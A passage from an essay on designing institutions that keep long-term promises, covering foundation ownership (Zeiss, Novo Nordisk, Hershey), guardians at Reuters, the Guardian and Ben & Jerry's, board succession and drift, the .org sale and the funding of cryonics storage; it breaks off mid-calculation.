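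The move also broke a rule that Abbe had made unamendable. His statute barred any change to its first four sections, and the third fixed the foundation's seat in Jena. The Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung (2024) statute names both Heidenheim and Jena in that section. Section 4, which used to provide for the commissioner, now provides for a shareholder council. Both changes were sensible, and a foundation that had obeyed the original wording might not have survived the division of Germany.

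### The reform of 2004

Until 2004 the foundation ran Zeiss and Schott directly, so the two businesses belonged to one legal entity and each was liable for the other's debts. *Green light for SCHOTT AG* (2004) reports that this was the last such arrangement in Germany and that foreign business partners did not recognise the legal form. *Carl Zeiss Restructures* (2004) reports that Zeiss's chief executive called conversion crucial to the company's growth targets. After Germany's Federal High Court ruled on a challenge to an earlier amendment, the foundation turned each business into a separate stock company and kept all the shares.

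The statute still forbids the foundation to sell those shares or let anyone else invest in either company unless a company's survival is threatened. Even then, the two state science ministers and three shareholder council members who make up the foundation's two governing bodies must all agree. If they sell part of a threatened company, the money goes first to that company, so they cannot use a crisis to raise money for other projects.

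The ministers can amend most other terms only if legal, technical or economic changes have made a term impossible, unworkable or plainly contrary to Abbe's intentions, and then only as far as necessary. They must publish their reasons and get the foundation supervisor's approval. Any employee of the companies, member of the executive boards or descendant of Abbe living in Germany (to the third generation) can sue within twelve months to reverse the amendment.

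This right to sue is the best part of the design. Zeiss and Schott employees can demand that a court review the reasons for a change, whereas the art students who opposed moving the Barnes gallery had no standing. But employees have their own interests, and would probably notice a cut in pensions much sooner than a decline in the foundation's support for science.

### What the Danish studies found

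Economists have good reason to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, because their boards choose their own successors, do not profit personally from good results and have no owner who can dismiss them. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) adds that these companies may lack capital if they cannot sell shares, though patience might help a company whose research takes decades to pay off.

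Denmark has enough foundation-owned companies to compare their performance with that of other companies. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, used the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that those owned by foundations did slightly better than those owned by families or dispersed investors. Thomsen, Børsting and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners*, found that Danish foundations kept their companies for longer than other owners did. Foundation-owned companies also borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and were more likely to survive. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), which reviews research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable, but warns that it depends on good governance,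 which "cannot be taken for granted".

These companies are not a random sample, because founders give foundations businesses that have already succeeded, and a sample of the largest companies leaves out those that later shrank or failed. Suppose that half of all new firms are strong, with a 1% chance of failing each year, and half are weak, with a 5% chance. Suppose also that founders donate only firms that have lasted 30 years, and that the foundations do nothing to help them survive. About 55% of the donated firms would last another 40 years, compared with 40% of new firms over their first 40, entirely because many weak firms had failed before anyone could donate them.

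Comparing companies of the same age, size and industry removes part of this problem. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project to match such firms internationally. Matching cannot account for differences missing from the data, such as a founder's judgement about which firm was fit to run without an owner. Survival is also an awkward measure because a foundation that refuses to sell prevents its company from being bought and absorbed by a rival, while other companies may disappear from the records this way even if their businesses are thriving.

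The evidence seems strong enough to reject the prediction that a company without ordinary owners will usually be run badly. It is much weaker evidence that foundation ownership makes a company last. The studies measured profits, debt and survival, so they are of little help in judging whether promises are kept.

### Novo Nordisk replaces its board

Replacing managers less often could reflect patience or weak supervision. A foundation did intervene recently at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns more than 25% of the company's shares and has more than 70% of the votes, according to Parameter's *Novo Nordisk board resigns in power struggle with top shareholder*.

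By October 2025 Novo Nordisk's share price had fallen by over 40% that year, the company was losing customers to the American company Eli Lilly, and it had already replaced its chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported that the board and the foundation then disagreed about the pace of change. The board proposed adding a few directors with new skills while keeping some continuity. The foundation wanted a "more extensive reconfiguration" (Pharmaceutical Technology, *Novo Nordisk board members step down*). Its chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, who had once run the company, said the two sides could not agree.

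The board could not win a vote against the foundation. On 21 October the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. Nordic Life Science's *Novo Nordisk Board Members leave* (2025) lists the remaining directors as four elected by employees and Kasim Kutay, who runs the foundation's holding company. Shareholders elected Sørensen as chair on 14 November.

The foundation acted quickly when it thought the company was in trouble, which is evidence against the idea that such owners don't bother to supervise. But the dispute was about commercial strategy, so it does not show that the foundation would give up profit for a principle. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation replaces pharma's board, revealing deep divisions over leadership* reports that Sørensen would chair both the company and the foundation. He gave up a third post, as chair of the holding company, according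 to Novo Holdings (2025). If his strategy fails, the job of replacing him falls to the foundation he leads, and the investors who own most of the shares do not have the votes to do it.

### Hershey's trustees try to sell

The trust behind the Milton Hershey School, a boarding school for children in need in Pennsylvania, had controlled the Hershey chocolate company since 1918. In July 2002 its trustees said they were looking for a buyer for the company. Education Week reported that the trust owned about a third of the company's equity and three quarters of its votes, and that the trustees argued they had a duty to diversify. Their argument was reasonable, because trust law generally expects trustees to spread their risks, and a bad decade for chocolate could have hurt the school.

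Sitkoff and Klick (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, record that Hershey's shares rose 25%, from $62.50 to $78.30, on news of a possible sale. The chewing gum maker Wrigley bid $12 billion. Residents of the town of Hershey marched in protest, and the attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a local court to stop the trustees. He argued that a sale would cause "irreparable harm" to the town. The court granted a temporary injunction. Komoroski recounts that a higher court upheld it, and that the trustees then settled and voted against selling. The shares fell back to $65.00.

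The trust's main beneficiary was the school, but Fisher, who needed voters' support, defended the town's jobs and tax base. *Charity and Children Suffer as Hershey's Board Fends Off Lucrative Merger Bid*, an opinion article in the Chronicle of Philanthropy, says that Fisher and the judge then removed all ten trustees who had voted for the sale. It accuses the new board of putting the local economy first and spending $21 million on an insolvent golf course. The author is a fierce critic of the trust, but the school did bear a financial risk for the town's benefit. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hershey Co. losing money while preserving its trust* (2008) found that Hershey's shares had returned almost nothing over five years, while those of Nestlé, a rejected bidder, had returned 19% a year, enough to more than double an investor's money.

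Trustees of a trust that owns a company may have proper reasons for wanting to sell it. A founder who wants them to keep it should say so in the deed, explain whether the company matters for its income or for its own sake, and release them from the duty to diversify. Abbe's successors have a rule of this kind, with an exception for emergencies. Hershey's trustees had to find out in court what their state would allow when they tried to sell, and the judge ordered them to notify the attorney general before trying again, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*.

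### Two guardians of journalism

Reuters, the London news agency, had principles that forbade control by "any one interest, group or faction". To protect them, its articles of association barred anyone from holding 15% or more of its shares. A separate company run by trustees also held a single £1 Founders Share. Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report on Form 20-F* (2008) lists about 1.4 billion ordinary shares alongside it. With this share, the trustees could cast as many votes as they needed to pass or defeat any resolution if anyone acquired or tried to acquire 30% of Reuters.

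In 2007 Thomson, a Canadian publisher and data company, offered £8.7 billion for Reuters. The deal would give Woodbridge, the Thomson family's holding company, 53% of the merged business. The trustees could have stopped it, but Finextra's *Reuters agrees to Thomson takeover* (2007) reports that they resolved to support it. Unions accused them of "riding a coach and horses" through the principles, according to Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007). The merger went ahead in 2008, and Woodbridge had about 54% of the votes that May, according to The Baron's *Thomson family raises its stake* (2008).

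In return, the trustees received commitments to the principles. According to an account of the terms published by Finextra, both companies in the merged group would adopt them and issue a Founders Share, and Woodbridge undertook to use its votes to support them. Woodbridge's undertaking was a buyer's promise, like the one Unilever made about Ben & Jerry's independent board. The trustees may also have been right to accept the deal. Another of the principles calls on Reuters to keep developing its business to remain a leading news provider, and they could reasonably think a larger company would do that better. They had no instructions on which principle took priority, and they did not need outside approval for their choice.

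In 1936 John Scott, whose family owned the Guardian, transferred the newspaper to the Scott Trust to protect its independence. The trust owned the business outright, so no outside shareholder could ask it to accept a takeover. In 2008 the trustees replaced the trust with a company, which Companies House's *Company Overview for THE SCOTT TRUST LIMITED* records as incorporated on 24 September. A company, unlike a private trust, has no time limit, so this change removed a weakness in Scott's original arrangement. But a British company's members can normally rewrite its articles with three quarters of the votes, so the new form is not necessarily harder to change.

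Both sets of trustees could change the arrangement they were guarding. The Scott trustees did so to preserve the Guardian's independence by other means, while the Reuters trustees let in the kind of owner their rule was meant to exclude. The people involved may partly explain the difference, but what they owned also mattered. The Reuters trustees had to accept or reject an offer that would pay the company's other shareholders a great deal. The Scott trustees owned the whole company and had no investors to satisfy. They also had their own money, from an endowment that, according to UKSIF's *The Scott Trust Endowment Ltd*, exists to secure the Guardian's independence "in perpetuity".

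Even so, these arrangements protected only what their stated purposes covered. In December 2024 the Scott Trust agreed to sell the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, to the start-up Tortoise Media, despite strikes by journalists at both papers.

### Choosing among the forms

A founder who cared only about durability should copy Zeiss, with full ownership by a foundation, a ban on selling, an emergency exception and many people who can sue. Under this arrangement, neither Zeiss nor Schott can sell shares in itself to the public. A company that can grow from its profits can tolerate that restriction, but it would rule out a business that needs many billions before it makes a profit. Such a business could use high-vote shares, as Novo Nordisk does. Its founder should work out in advance how much new stock it can issue before the foundation loses its majority of votes.

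A special share puts the fewest limits on raising money, but it protects only against the events its wording covers, and the holder can still allow those. The founder could require a second body's consent before the holder waives a right, or make the block automatic unless a court lifts it. Either would have made the Reuters trustees explain to someone who could refuse why the merger served the principles, though it might also have lost Reuters a good merger.

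Accountability is the hardest problem for all three. Hoffmann-Becking asks for whom the people who hold Bosch's votes are trustees. The charity that gets the dividends is not supposed to direct them, and no shareholder can remove them if they are incompetent or high-handed. A founder can add a council to dismiss bad board members, but then nobody can dismiss the council. He says public supervisors in Germany step in only in extreme cases, and IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* notes that enforcement varies between countries. Politicians can intervene where supervisors don't, as at Zeiss, but Hershey's experience suggests that they may defend their voters instead of the purpose.

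The most practical remedy is probably to leave the controller in place but let several kinds of people challenge a few kinds of decision in court, such as selling the company or amending its purpose. The challengers should include some who lose if the promise is broken and some who gain nothing either way. These lawsuits can stop a particular act, but they cannot make the controllers run the ordinary business well, so a founder who chooses any of these forms still depends heavily on how the controllers pick their successors.

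## Choosing successors, and detecting drift and capture

A founder picks the first trustees or directors, but other people will pick nearly all the later ones. The board can choose them itself, the institution's members can elect them, or an outside body can appoint them. A founder can also stagger the terms so that only some seats open at a time.

### Ways to fill a seat

The members of a self-perpetuating board choose their own successors, as the Hershey trustees and the directors of OpenAI's foundation do. This stops outsiders from buying or voting their way in, and it lets trustees look for people who understand the purpose. But nobody outside can correct a bad choice. The main danger is drift. Trustees tend to pick people they know and agree with, so a board that has lost interest in its purpose will probably recruit others who don't care about it either.

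Election by members is more open to capture, because joining is usually cheap and few members vote. In 1977 gun-rights activists at the annual meeting of the US National Rifle Association voted out leaders who wanted to concentrate on sport and conservation. The activists thought they were rescuing the association from drift, but the leaders they removed could call the same vote capture. In cryonics, Alcor's directors choose their own successors, while the Cryonics Institute's members elect its directors.

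An outside body can correct a board that has become complacent, but it brings its own interests and may come under new control. Abbe entrusted the Zeiss foundation to a government department, and a Nazi governor later took over that role. A founder can reduce this risk by giving a few board seats to each of several bodies that are independent of one another, since a change of government could otherwise affect them all at once.

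Staggered terms slow a takeover, but they can also slow its reversal. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, elects five of its fifteen directors each year, so even a group that won every contest would need two elections to gain a majority. In 2004 candidates who wanted the club to campaign for lower immigration ran for the board and lost heavily. If they and their allies had won control, their opponents might have needed two elections to win it back. Staggering gives much less protection to a board that appoints its own members, because the same majority fills each vacancy.

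### Seven generations of trustees

If each generation of appointees keeps the founders' reading of the purpose with probability 0.9, the chance that this reading survives seven generations is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a probability of 0.985 per generation.

This assumes that nobody restores the founders' reading once a board has lost it. If each later generation has a 30% chance of restoring it, the chance that the board holds that reading after seven generations rises to 76%. Cutting the chance of loss from 10% to 4%, with no chance of recovery, would do about as well (75%). Over twenty generations, though, the chance is 75% with recovery and only 44% with the lower rate of loss. A founder should therefore work at least as hard on ways to restore a purpose, such as a right to sue, as on finding faithful trustees.

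The calculation treats a generation as one person, but a board decides by majority. Suppose nine trustees retire together after the majority has chosen nine successors. The majority wants people who share its reading, but it may misjudge each one, independently of the others. It loses control of the board if it misjudges five or more.

| Share of appointees misjudged | Chance of losing the majority in one generation | Chance of never losing it in seven |
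|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 99% |
| 20% | 2% | 87% |
| 30% | 10% | 48% |
| 40% | 27% | 11% |

A board that misjudges 30% of its appointees has about the same chance as in the simple calculation. For decades it would have just under three dissenters on average, and they would lose every vote on the purpose. Then one unlucky set of appointments would give the dissenters five seats. They would choose the next board with the same skill, so on average just over six of its members would share their view. Control changes all at once, even though opinion on the board may have shifted slowly, and the new majority is as hard to dislodge as the old one was.

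Real boards replace people a few at a time, which spreads the switch over several years. Boards probably judge candidates less accurately as fewer candidates have known the founders, and their mistakes are not independent if every candidate comes from the same circle. A founder could instead let each trustee name only their own successor. Dissent would then build up one seat at a time, and outsiders could notice it early, but the majority could no longer make up for one trustee's poor choice.

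### Drift or learning

*The Governance of Social Enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) examines why businesses with a social purpose lose it. Some of these businesses, such as lenders to the poor, sell to the people they exist to help. In others, one group pays and another benefits, so managers have a financial reason to attend to the payers. The paper argues that new legal forms have limits, and that boards have to balance their businesses' social and commercial aims. If an AI developer is meant to benefit humanity but sells to companies, its customers are a small part of the people it is meant to serve, so its board would need some other way to hear from the rest.

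Compartamos, a Mexican lender to poor women, began as a nonprofit. In 2007, when it was charging borrowers more than 80% interest a year, its owners sold shares to the public at a large profit. Critics thought it had abandoned its purpose. Its defenders replied that high profits had let it reach many more borrowers, which was also part of its purpose.

Grimes, Williams and Zhao (2019) discuss this kind of disagreement in *Anchors Aweigh*. They note that an organisation that acts inconsistently can lose its reputation and its supporters' commitment, but may have to act inconsistently to survive in a changing world. Part of their theory covers how to respond when outsiders perceive drift. Both papers are theoretical, so neither measures how often drift happens or how well any remedy works.

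The Ford Foundation is the best-known disputed case of institutional drift. Edsel Ford, president of the car company, set it up in 1936 for "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes". His son, Henry Ford II, resigned from its board forty years later. Capital Research Center's *Foundation Watch*, which is hostile to the foundation, dates his letter to 11 December 1976 and says he was the last family member on a board of fourteen. Ford wrote that "the foundation is a creature of capitalism" and that this would shock many people who worked in philanthropy. Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords* notes that most coverage ignored several other complaints in the letter.

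The foundation's charter never mentioned free enterprise, although Capital Research Center concludes that the foundation had abandoned it. Ford himself had more influence over the foundation than almost anyone. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2018), he appointed the committee that drafted its mission and played a dominant part in choosing its successive leaders. The article also rejects the milder charge of "donor neglect", because Ford had been shaping the foundation all along.

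On this evidence, the foundation had moved away from Ford's outlook but not from its charter. The trustees, including Ford, approved its programmes openly, so this was not drift in the sense of a change nobody decided on. It is harder to say whether the trustees had learned something. They had if they could name a fact about the world that made the new programme a better way to serve the purpose, but "scientific, educational, and charitable" is so broad that almost any programme would pass that test. The committee's report was more useful than the charter for judging this, because it gave later trustees a dated statement to compare their work with. A founder who wants a broad charter could require each board to publish such a statement and explain any departure from the last one. The Ford Foundation has since reconciled with the family, and now quotes Ford's line about capitalism with approval.

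### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's, a Vermont ice cream maker known for progressive causes, in 1978. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 it agreed to a takeover by Unilever, a much larger consumer goods company. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how the new board's eleven seats were filled. Unilever filled two, and the other nine belonged to "Class I" directors, who chose their own successors. Only a majority of the Class I directors could ask for one of them to be removed.

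The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and it appointed the chief executive, who controlled the staff. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that selling its ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank was inconsistent with its values, and that it would not renew the contract of its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, after 2022. The chief executive added, against the board's wishes, that the brand would stay in Israel under another arrangement. Fried and Reiter say that Israeli law prevented Zinger from refusing to sell in the settlements while selling elsewhere in the country. At least six US states ordered their pension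 funds to sell Unilever's securities.

Unilever overrode the board in June 2022 by giving Zinger permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the West Bank under Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued to block the deal. According to Fortune (2022), it argued that the founders had insisted on explicit language to protect the brand. They settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups, and later agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

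The Ben & Jerry's board sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of blocking the board's statements on Gaza and withholding promised money. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, saying that its trustees had resisted an audit. That December Unilever completed the spin-off of its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum then changed the Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit Class I directors to nine years, counting years already served. This removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors were gone, leaving only two people linked to the parent company and Unilever, according to Bloomberg's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

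The former directors challenged the new bylaws in court, and Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026) reports that the foundation joined them in March. On 21 August the judge dismissed seven of their ten claims and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he held that the agreement gave neither the Class I directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, including over who sits on the board. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over the missed payments.

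The following week the company named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). A spokesperson answered that the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors have backgrounds in fields including civil rights, free speech and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*), so Magnum has not simply filled the seats with its own managers. But directors who know that the owner removed their predecessors may be careful about which causes they take up.

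Both sides say they are saving the mission. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reports that Magnum accused Mittal in September of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional". Mittal, who is suing both companies for defamation, calls their account "inverted logic", because the board existed to protect the mission (FoodNavigator's *Unilever faces defamation suit from former Ben & Jerry's chair* (2026)). Fried and Reiter think the 2021 decision went beyond the mission, which was supposed to be "nonpartisan" and listed priorities such as sustainability and farming. But the mission statement also included eliminating injustices in "international communities", which the directors could fairly read as covering the West Bank. Like the Ford Foundation's charter, the statement was too broad to settle the argument.

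The agreement also made the directors responsible for the brand without giving them control of the staff, the website or the money. They could announce a boycott, but Unilever could make sure it failed. The ruling in August revealed another weakness, because directors who cannot sue over their own replacement stay only if the owner lets them.

### Should investors be able to remove a guardian?

A mission guardian is a person or body with power to override a company's investors for the sake of its mission. Critics usually expect guardians to do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff want their shares to rise in value. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) notes that investors who invest in stages can press a company to give safety a lower priority.

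Fried and Reiter argue that guardians may also do too much. A public mission is too open-ended for anyone to write a contract that rewards guardians for serving it well, and nobody can dismiss guardians for poor service if they choose their own successors. They may then harm investors and defeat their own mission at once, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Their first example is Ben & Jerry's, whose directors tried to end sales in the West Bank but ended up with a licensee who could sell there permanently. Their other example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and reinstated him within days.

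They therefore favour letting a large majority of investors remove the guardians, as Anthropic does. They expect the threat of removal to deter guardians from acting unreasonably. They think investors would be unlikely to remove guardians for responding to a real danger to humanity, partly for fear of public criticism or government action. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that a founder should "imagine successors who are not as congenial" as the people in charge now, which is good advice for any self-perpetuating board.

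However, a guardian whom investors can dismiss may be unable to do the job. A company most needs a guardian when keeping its promise is expensive, which is also when investors have most reason to dismiss one. Before an accident, investors and guardians may honestly disagree about whether the danger is real, so investors could remove a guardian who was right without thinking they were being reckless. The threat of dismissal affects what guardians do even if nobody carries it out. Fried expects guardians to "back off" from plans that investors really dislike, but some of those plans will be the ones the guardians were appointed to carry out. He and Reiter accept that an override makes guardians more likely to do too little.

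Fried and Reiter's evidence comes from only three companies, and Anthropic's guardians have not faced a comparable public crisis. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The harm to Unilever's investors is hard to measure. They count almost $10 billion of market value lost in a short period around the announcement, but Unilever also published disappointing results at about that time. The phrase "the opposite of their mission" is also a little strong, since the directors won a promise of money for Palestinian farmers, and Zinger did not get the English trademarks. The Reuters trustees look like a fourth case, because they could outvote every other shareholder to protect editorial principles. They seem to have erred, if at all, by doing too little.

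The sample shows that irremovable guardians can do serious damage, but not how often they will, or that investors are the right people to remove them. A better design would let investors bring a case against a guardian, require a court or another independent body to find misconduct or a clear departure from the mission, and let somebody else choose the replacement. Investors could then have a bad guardian removed without gaining control of the seat. This would be slower than an override by vote and might be too slow to stop a ruinous decision, so the independent body could have power to suspend such a decision while it heard the case.

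### The attempt to buy .org

Public Interest Registry, a nonprofit, manages internet addresses ending in .org, which many charities use. Another nonprofit, the Internet Society, controls the registry. In November 2019 the society agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.13 billion (Murphy, 2020, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). Earlier that year, the registry's new contract had removed a cap on .org prices.

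The society had a respectable reason to sell, because the money would have given it a large endowment for its other work. But the owners of about 10.5 million .org names would have depended on a company with investors to repay, and they had no vote on the sale. Many .org users saw the deal as capture because Ethos would have gained control of a public resource and a strong reason to run it for profit.

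ICANN, the California nonprofit that coordinates internet addresses, could veto the sale because the registry's contract required its consent to any change of control. Charities and digital rights groups campaigned against the sale. ICANN's *Board Activities and Meetings* records that it asked the registry for more information three times, and that the registry answered the last request with revised public interest commitments. In April 2020 California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, urged ICANN to refuse, according to iTnews' *ICANN nixes ISOC .org deal with private equity firm Ethos Capital*. The board refused consent on 30 April, citing among its reasons "unacceptable uncertainty" over the registry's future (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2020).

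ICANN called the refusal "the right thing to do", but it may also have been the safer choice. Domain Name Wire suggests that ICANN might have weighed a court fight with Ethos against one with Becerra. ICANN's resolution also let the registry reapply if a Pennsylvania court approved its conversion into a for-profit company.

ICANN would not have received the $1.13 billion, and it answered to an official who opposed the sale. But no one outside could make the Reuters trustees use their veto, and the attorney general in the Barnes case sided with the trustees. A founder can give a body that won't share in the price a veto over any sale, and should also make sure someone can hold that body to account.

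### Signs to look for

The people running an institution are badly placed to notice its drift and have no reason to report its capture. An outsider with access to the minutes and accounts could look for the signs below. Each also has a harmless explanation, so a sign is a reason to ask questions, not proof of drift or capture.

| Sign | Suggests | Case | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' profits grow while the people in the stated purpose pay high prices | Drift | Compartamos | The profits pay for serving more people |
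| Someone close to the founder objects, and no written statement of the mission can settle the matter | Drift | Ford Foundation | The objector is defending a personal outlook |
| New eligibility rules remove several critics at once | Capture | Ben & Jerry's term limit | Long-serving directors had become stale |
| The owner cuts off money to a body that is in dispute with it | Capture | Ben & Jerry's Foundation | The accounts really did need an audit |
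| A controller agrees to a sale that pays it but not the people who rely on the service | Capture | .org | The money would support other public work |
| Politicians who want a rule changed replace the judges who will interpret it | Capture | Honduras | The old judges had behaved badly |

None of these would necessarily reveal that a self-perpetuating board was about to switch sides, because the old majority would still be winning every vote. A founder could require the board to publish how many members supported each appointment and each important decision about the organisation's purpose. If that number fell from eight to six over a decade, people who relied on the promise would have some warning before the old majority was lost.

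## Paying for a promise that must last a century

A board can stay loyal to its founders' purpose for a century and still break its promise because the money has run out. Cryonics organisations show this clearly, because their main duty costs money every year and may long outlast the people who took it on.

Cryonics organisations promise to cool a member's body, or only the head, soon after legal death and to keep it cold indefinitely, usually in liquid nitrogen at −196°C. Nobody has ever revived a person stored this way, and Fortune (2024) reports that many experts consider the idea far-fetched. In Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, a researcher who has spent a career developing preservation techniques accepts that revival may never be possible. Whatever the odds of revival, storage is a good test of long-term custody, because an inspector can check whether a body is still frozen and a single long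 lapse in cooling permanently breaks the promise.

### Nine people at Chatsworth

Early cryonics organisations usually relied on relatives to keep paying for storage. Perry (1992) counts seventeen documented freezings up to the end of 1973, all but one of which failed. Perhaps five or six later ones failed too. Most of the relatives had no plans to be frozen themselves, and they stopped paying for ordinary reasons. One son moved to Australia and no longer wanted the expense. Another family refused to pay after two weeks.

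The worst losses happened at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, where Robert Nelson, head of the Cryonics Society of California, had bought an underground vault. In May 1970 he lowered in an insulated capsule holding four people. Their relatives stopped paying, and Perry thinks Nelson quietly let the four thaw by about the end of 1971. Around mid-1974, a second capsule, holding three people, turned out to have had no liquid nitrogen for "a long interval". Nelson nevertheless froze a six-year-old boy that October, and in 1976 he put a man in the boy's capsule. He gave up on both in April 1979.

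In all, nine people thawed at Chatsworth. Reporters are said to have forced the crypt open in 1979. They found no bodies in the parts they could reach, but one described a sickening stench.

Nelson had been expected to store one woman but never did. Her children sued him, and relatives of people in the crypt joined them. The magazine Cryonics reported in 1981 that the trial had opened in Los Angeles. The court found that Nelson had committed fraud, and that he and the mortician who helped him had intentionally caused emotional distress. It awarded nearly $1 million, of which the mortician's insurer paid $400,000. Nelson paid only his own legal fees. A right to sue is valuable when a court can order trustees to restore what was lost, but no court could do that here.

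Nelson said there had been no money, which was largely true. But he also took new patients after failing the earlier ones, which he could do because no outsider was checking the capsules.

Lack of money did not cause every cryonics failure. Mike Darwin, who helped to remove two women's bodies from a vault in New Jersey, said they were lost "not because of lack of money, but because of lack of sense". Nicholas DeBlasio, a policeman, looked after the vault himself and kept the bodies of his wife and another woman there, in a capsule with no instruments to show the temperature or the nitrogen level. He checked it every seven weeks, by which time the nitrogen had nearly run out. Ice formed on the lid, and in 1978 somebody broke the ice with a hammer or something similar, which made the insulation leak. After further failures, DeBlasio had both women buried in 1980.

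### Why James Bedford is still frozen

James Bedford, a psychology professor, is the only person frozen before 1974 who is still in storage. Nelson's group froze him in January 1967 and promptly handed him over to his relatives. Perry thinks this saved him. The relatives sent him to a company in Arizona run by a wigmaker. The wigmaker left the business after about two years because it made no profit. Bedford's son stored him at several places over about two decades, then gave Alcor both care and custody. Cryonics (1991), by then Alcor's magazine, reports that staff moved him in May 1991 from the capsule he had occupied for 18 years.

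Bedford's guardian did not depend on any storage company and could move him when one closed. Other patients had relatives with the same power, but it did not protect them. Louis Nisco ended up with Nelson, who offered the lowest storage rates, and Steven Mandell's mother moved him to Nelson from New York to save money. Both thawed at Chatsworth. The power to move a patient helps only if its holder cares more about the quality of the custodian than about the price.

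Perry concludes that only people who have arranged their own preservation should look after frozen patients or pay for their care. This would give custodians a strong motive to do the job well, but it wouldn't make them competent. DeBlasio, for example, was devoted to his wife, but his capsule still failed.

### Payment in advance

Alcor says it has never lost a patient because relatives stopped paying. It accepts only arrangements that make the whole sum available within a few days of legal death, and most members name Alcor as the beneficiary of a life insurance policy. Insurance lets people with little money promise a large amount. *The Total Cost of Biostasis* (2025) gives premiums as low as $30 a month for storage with Tomorrow Biostasis, a Berlin company that charges members €200,000 for a whole body.

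The cheapest life insurance policies run for a fixed term, so a member who outlives the policy has no funding. Inflation is easier to overlook, but if someone takes out an $80,000 policy at 35 and dies at 85, and prices rise by 2.5% a year, the payment will be worth about $23,000 in today's money. Many members never arrange funding. The Cryonics Institute, a Michigan organisation founded in 1976, had 1,991 living members in December 2024, but only 787 had funded contracts (Cryonics Institute, 2024).

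A custodian paid in advance also holds a large sum that it may be tempted to spend on something else. By late 1991 Alcor's fund for patient care had reached almost $1 million and was by far its largest asset. Its directors feared that they would lose the money in a lawsuit or be tempted to use it when finances were tight. They decided to put it in a separate trust, which took nearly eight years. They created the Patient Care Trust in May 1997 and made it irrevocable in May 1999. The law regards the patients as dead, so they could not be beneficiaries, and Alcor is the beneficiary on their behalf.

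The trust has five unpaid trustees. Under the deed, Alcor must choose people who have signed up for preservation, and at least three must have a relative or partner in storage. Only one may sit on Alcor's board. Alcor's directors elect the trustees by a two-thirds vote for staggered five-year terms. The directors can remove a trustee early only by a unanimous vote, and they may remove no more than two in a year. Ben & Jerry's directors had no such protection when their parent company removed three of them with one new bylaw.

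Alcor sends the trustees an itemised bill for patient care, and they can approve or refuse each item. An arbitrator settles any dispute. The trustees may also pay to revive patients if this doesn't endanger those still in storage, and may fund research once the year's investment income exceeds the cost of care by at least 30%. Any amendment needs the consent of every trustee and every Alcor director, and even they cannot change the trust's ultimate purpose. However, if a court or the tax authorities ever find the trust invalid, its assets go back to Alcor, where they would again be exposed to lawsuits and tight budgets.

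In 2018 the trustees moved more than $12 million into a second trust, the Alcor Care Trust, because lawyers thought the first was still vulnerable to lawsuits. This made the money safer from outsiders but gave Alcor's directors majority control over it. The legal rules for this kind of trust require three of the five trustees to be Alcor directors, while the original trust gave directors only one vote in five.

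The operating agreement (Alcor 2017, amended 2023) provides some protection. The trustees normally cannot act unless at least one trustee who is not an Alcor director takes part, and research grants need 80% support from three separate bodies. But three directors can fill a vacancy among the trustees by themselves, so they could choose compliant colleagues as seats came open.

### What a permanent cost requires

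Suppose a custodian must spend an amount c at the end of every year forever, and its investments earn a return r after inflation. It needs capital of c/r, because that earns c each year and covers the cost without reducing the capital. A cost of $1,000 a year requires $50,000 at a 2% return and $100,000 at 1%.

If the cost grows by g a year on top of inflation, the custodian has to leave part of the return in the fund to pay for later increases. It then needs c/(r − g). For a cost that starts at $1,000 a year, this gives:

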